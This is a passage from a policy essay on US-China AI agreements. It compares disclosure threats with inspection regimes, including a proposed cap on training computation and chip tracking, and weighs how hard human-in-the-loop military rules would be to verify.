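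Both measures avoid the worst weakness of a disclosure threat: the holder may decide not to carry it out. But they require a state to give up something valuable. For example, if the United States dismantles the centre and China secretly keeps its own, the United States could not quickly catch up. Governments will therefore probably take such steps only gradually or in exchange for similar ones.

Recent American policy has mostly done little to convince Beijing that Washington means to hold back. Five days after the September summit, the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare, according to Frudd. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips. Neither measure contradicts a rule that humans must take part in major decisions, but neither is reassuring. Bessent's plan for the two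 countries to exchange methods of testing models before release, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), is more so, though it would not prevent either side from training anything.

### What verification adds

In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a proposal that relies on inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, suggests that the United States and China lead a coalition to restrict the training of AI models and dangerous AI research. It defines superintelligence as AI far more capable than humans, which is narrower than the Trump administration's definition.

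One proposal would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Governments would track AI chips and keep all but the smallest groups of them in facilities open to inspection. The cutoff would be the capacity of sixteen Nvidia H100s, a chip introduced in 2022. At about 40% of their maximum speed, sixteen H100s would take roughly five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a government could leave such small groups unmonitored without much danger, as long as nobody linked many of them together.

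A disclosure threat punishes a breach that the holder has already discovered. Inspectors can discover the breach, and early enough to limit what the violator gains. Suppose China begins a forbidden run that would be worth 10 to it if completed. If inspectors notice after a fifth of the run and China then has to stop, the run may have brought it only 2. Even the modest additional loss of 6.8 in the earlier table would then deter it. Because verification makes a breach less profitable, it does not depend on a large exposure loss, so it works better than a disclosure threat when exposure would hurt the two governments unequally.

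Inspectors also produce evidence that both sides have agreed to collect. Washington could cite their findings without endangering an engineer or revealing how it reads Chinese messages. A government that has complied benefits too, because it can disprove a mistaken accusation. Inspectors can keep working after an election unless the new government expels them.

However, they cannot force a government to stop, as North Korea showed in 1993. Other states must still decide how to respond, for example with sanctions or by resuming their own programmes. Scher and colleagues also concede that better training methods could make limits on computation less effective and that governments lack the political will to adopt their plan. Trump said in September that he did not want the two countries to open their AI work to each other. Euronews reported in November that he still opposed global rules (*Trump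 rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

The understanding described after Shenzhen would be harder to verify than a limit on training. A large training run needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Human involvement in a military decision may be no more than an officer pressing a button, and an army could change the software after the inspectors leave. Inspectors could examine procedures and records of exercises, but neither government is likely to let foreigners watch it prepare for war.

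Inspection on this scale is also difficult to hide. Foreign experts would visit data centres, operators would have to account for their chips, and legislatures would have to fund the inspections. Governments could keep technical findings confidential, as the IAEA does, but they would probably have to admit that the agreement existed.
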